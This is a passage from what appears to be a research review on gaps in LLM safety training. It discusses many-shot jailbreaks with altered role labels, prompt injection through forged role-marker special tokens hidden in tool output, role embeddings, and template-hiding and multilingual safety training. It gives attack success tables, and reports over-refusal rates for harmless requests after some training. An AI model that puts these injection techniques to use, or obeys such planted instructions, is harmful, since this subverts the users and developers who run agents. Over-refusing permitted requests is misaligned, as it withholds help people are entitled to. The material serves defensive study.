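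Insults were the exception, because new labels left the slope unchanged, as in the experiment by Anil and colleagues. But the level of the line moved in the opposite direction, so the new labels weakened the attack on Llama instead of strengthening it. The unchanged slope on Claude 2.0 also came from insults, so it may not hold for harmful questions.

Llama may have lost a signal that Claude 2.0 never had, because only Llama marks roles with special tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much such tokens matter when the visible text stays the same. They studied AI agents reading tool output, such as web search results, in which an attacker has hidden an instruction between forged role markers. The software can encode each forged marker as the real special token or as several ordinary tokens that spell the same characters.

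The table shows how often the agents called a harmful tool chosen by the attacker, in 400 test cases per model. In the last column, the attacker wrote the role labels as plain words.

| Model | Special tokens | Same text, ordinary tokens | Plain-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

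Spelling out a marker also adds tokens to the prompt, so the researchers ran a control that kept the special tokens and added the same number of tokens elsewhere. On Llama, the attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time. The special tokens themselves therefore accounted for most of the attack's success on three of the four models. Zhan and colleagues also compared three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. In each pair, the tuned model responded more strongly to the special tokens. We would expect this if models learn during fine-tuning that these tokens mark a real change of speaker.

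Qwen3-8B relied more on the text of the marker, and apparently used its reasoning to work out what the marker meant. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the success rate of attacks with ordinary tokens fell from 75% to 36%, while attacks with special tokens succeeded slightly more often. This somewhat supports Ackerman and Panickssery's suspicion that invented labels work better on models that can interpret them. But the experiment measured whether agents obeyed a hidden instruction, not whether they copied a pattern of harmful replies.

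### Where the dialogue sits

The position of the invented dialogue could explain the conflict even if the models do not differ. In the Llama experiment, the attack with invented labels sat inside one genuine user message, followed by a genuine assistant label. The prompt therefore ended in the format in which Llama had learned to refuse. In earlier experiments with inserted headers, a genuine assistant label could restore refusals even after thousands of tokens of harmful text.

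In the Claude experiment, by contrast, the published procedure scores every answer in the invented dialogue, and nearly all of these would have followed altered labels. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well the model predicted the next line of the dialogue, while the other study measured how the real assistant replied to a message containing a strange dialogue. A model could assign a high probability to an insult under "Answer" and still decline to produce one under its own label.

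This also weakens the Llama result as evidence against the idea that formats missing from safety training are dangerous. The attack was weaker with invented labels, which should be missing from the safety data. But the final reply still had the usual labels around it, so the format was familiar at the point where the model had to refuse.

A clearer experiment would use the same insults on one model and vary the labels inside the dialogue separately from the label just before the final reply. If altered labels helped the attacker only when they came just before the reply, the two studies would no longer conflict.

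A model trained to separate roles can also rely on the position of text instead. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that fine-tuned models treated only the text closest to the start of the prompt as a privileged system instruction. When other general instructions came first, the models were less likely to follow the important one. A model trained against embedded dialogues might similarly learn where attacks usually appear instead of who wrote them, so tests should place the dialogue at different points in the prompt.

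### Marking the speaker on every token

Role labels mark only the beginning or end of a message, and the model has to keep track of the speaker in between. As the role probes used by Ye and colleagues suggest, writing style can outweigh the label. Role embeddings are an attempt to solve this by adding a signal to every token:

input vector = token vector + role vector

The software adds one role vector to all text from the user and another to all text from the assistant. It chooses the vector based on where the text came from, so a user who types a fake assistant message cannot change it. In a stronger version, the software adds the vector again at later layers of the model.

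Early tests on Llama 3 suggested that role embeddings flattened the slope more than fine-tuning alone, but in later work Ackerman and Panickssery could not reliably improve on fine-tuning by using them. They tried vectors based on the difference between real user and assistant labels, the difference between the text inside those labels, and the model's ability to recognise its own writing. They also tried random vectors and vectors learned during training, at many layers and strengths. Without fine-tuning, the vectors either had no effect on the attack or also disrupted the model's normal use of its context. Adding them during fine-tuning did not solve the problem.

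In one experiment they first taught the model what the vectors meant by showing it random tokens, half marked as the user's and half as the assistant's, and training it to repeat only the assistant's. It learned to do this perfectly, but this did not help it refuse many-shot attacks at all. A model can therefore have accurate information about who wrote each token without that information affecting which behaviour it copies. These experiments added the vectors only after most of Llama's training was complete, and a model that had them from the start of fine-tuning might use them better.

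### Training with the template hidden

Tests on single requests without a chat template give more direct evidence about gaps in safety training. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models ordinary safety training and compared how often the models replied safely with and without the template. They then tried blocking the model's attention to the template tokens during part of training, while training it to give the same safe reply.

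The table shows how many percentage points the rate of safe replies fell when the researchers removed the template, averaged over three sets of malicious requests. A negative number means the model was safer without the template.

| Model | Before this training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with new method | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
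| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.2 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −1.3 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 12.9 | 13.5 | 5.4 |

For the two DeepSeek models, this is close to the control that the formatting experiment lacked. Removing the template made almost no difference before safety training but a considerable difference afterwards, so the training made safe behaviour depend on the template. Qwen3-4B already depended on its template before this training, perhaps because of earlier safety training.

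A smaller gap can be misleading, because the gap also shrinks when a model becomes less safe with its template. Without a template, the 7B model gave more safe replies after fine-tuning with the full method than after ordinary fine-tuning on one set of requests (96% compared with 78%), but slightly fewer on the other two. The full method also trains the model to answer harmless requests that contain alarming words, which seems to have made it more permissive. When Liu and colleagues used only the part that hides the template, the model gave more safe replies without a template on all three sets (81%, 94% and 84%, compared with about 77% to 78% after ordinary fine-tuning).

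However, that part did almost nothing to reduce excessive refusals. The model still refused 48% of harmless requests, compared with 34% under the full method. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the refusal rate was 74%, and the full method reduced it to 31%.

These results support the idea that safety training leaves gaps and that training on the missing condition can narrow them. They don't show that the models would handle invented or swapped labels, because the test removed the same kind of template that the researchers had hidden in training. Jiang and colleagues' training on altered formats had a similar limit.

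*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) reports that format can also affect attempts to restore a model's refusals after harmful fine-tuning. With one existing method, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 3.1% of the time when the defender used the same template as the attacker, but 46.3% when the defender used raw text. With a newer method, when the defender used the model's own template, attacks succeeded 2.1% to 2.4% of the time on Llama 2, 6.6% to 11.1% on Qwen2.5 and 5.1% to 5.6% on Gemma 2, depending on the attacker's template. The newer method was somewhat less effective when the defender used a different template.

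### Training in many languages

Adding languages to safety training can also reduce harmful answers, including in languages outside the training set. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) builds a training set in 44 languages from 2,000 English requests. Models often refuse to translate harmful text, so the researchers had a model replace the harmful phrases with placeholders, translate the rest, and then fill in the placeholders in the new language. Filling the same placeholders with harmless phrases produced matching requests that a model should answer.

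They fine-tuned several small models on refusals and helpful answers, then used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of its own replies. The table compares the original instruction-tuned models with the final versions. The first two pairs of columns cover requests based on HarmBench in up to 60 languages, and the last pair gives scores on the GSM8K maths problems. All figures are percentages.

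| Model | Harmful answers, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After | Maths, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 19.8 | 83.0 | 76.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 6.3 | 63.3 | 51.4 |

The gains were similar in languages the training set included and languages it left out, so a developer may not need examples of refusals in every language. This fits the evidence that models use much of the same refusal mechanism across languages. It also counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a model fails wherever its safety data contains no refusals.

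But the extra languages may not explain all of the improvement. The training also added many refusals of a particular kind, and the test requests came from the same translation process as the training data. A comparison with a copy trained on an equal amount of English data would show how much the variety of languages contributed.

Llama and Apertus got much worse at maths, which Neuwinger and colleagues think may reflect the quality of the general instructions they mixed in. The refusal rates are less certain. Human raters agreed that 91% of the supposedly harmful requests were harmful, but only 65% of the supposedly harmless ones were harmless, so some refusals counted as mistakes were probably reasonable.

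The safety training and tests used single requests, so they don't show whether the models would resist a many-shot prompt in another language. Ackerman and Panickssery's method could address that if a researcher translated the attack examples and varied their labels.

### What developers disclose

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta effectively neutralised many-shot attacks, even those with 256 examples, by training its models on safe replies after unsafe examples. Meta tested this with an invented chat history of unsafe requests and answers, followed by an unrelated final request. It also measured how often the models wrongly refused.

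Other researchers found Llama models easier to attack. Ackerman and Panickssery got inappropriate replies to 21% to 46% of harmful questions with at most 48 examples, and Kim and colleagues had high success rates on Llama 3.1 70B with very long prompts. Part of the difference may be that the final request was unrelated to the examples. Anil and colleagues found that the attack failed on requests about deception when all the examples were about discrimination, but worked when the examples covered many other topics. A test with an ordinary chat history would also provide little evidence about altered labels.

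Giving a model more time to reason can also help. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested many-shot attacks on reasoning models and found that, for an attack of fixed size, success tended towards zero as the models used more computing power to answer. On a rule-following task, though, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful.

Filtering of role tokens is easiest to check in open models, where anyone can inspect the tokeniser. An option in Hugging Face's software encodes special tokens in user text as ordinary ones, but only if the developer has declared them special. Zhan and colleagues found that 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face had tool-use markers that this option would miss. Success rates for attacks that used only these markers were 9 to 20 percentage points higher when the markers kept their reserved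 tokens.

Even complete filtering would not stop an attacker who tries enough variations. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the forged markers encoded as ordinary text, the best of six simple variations succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 98% for the undefended attack. When the researchers searched through more than 100 alternatives, success rose to 92%. Some ordinary tokens have internal representations close enough to those of the special tokens to have much the same effect. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on commercial models that accept only text, because they can't control which tokens the model receives.
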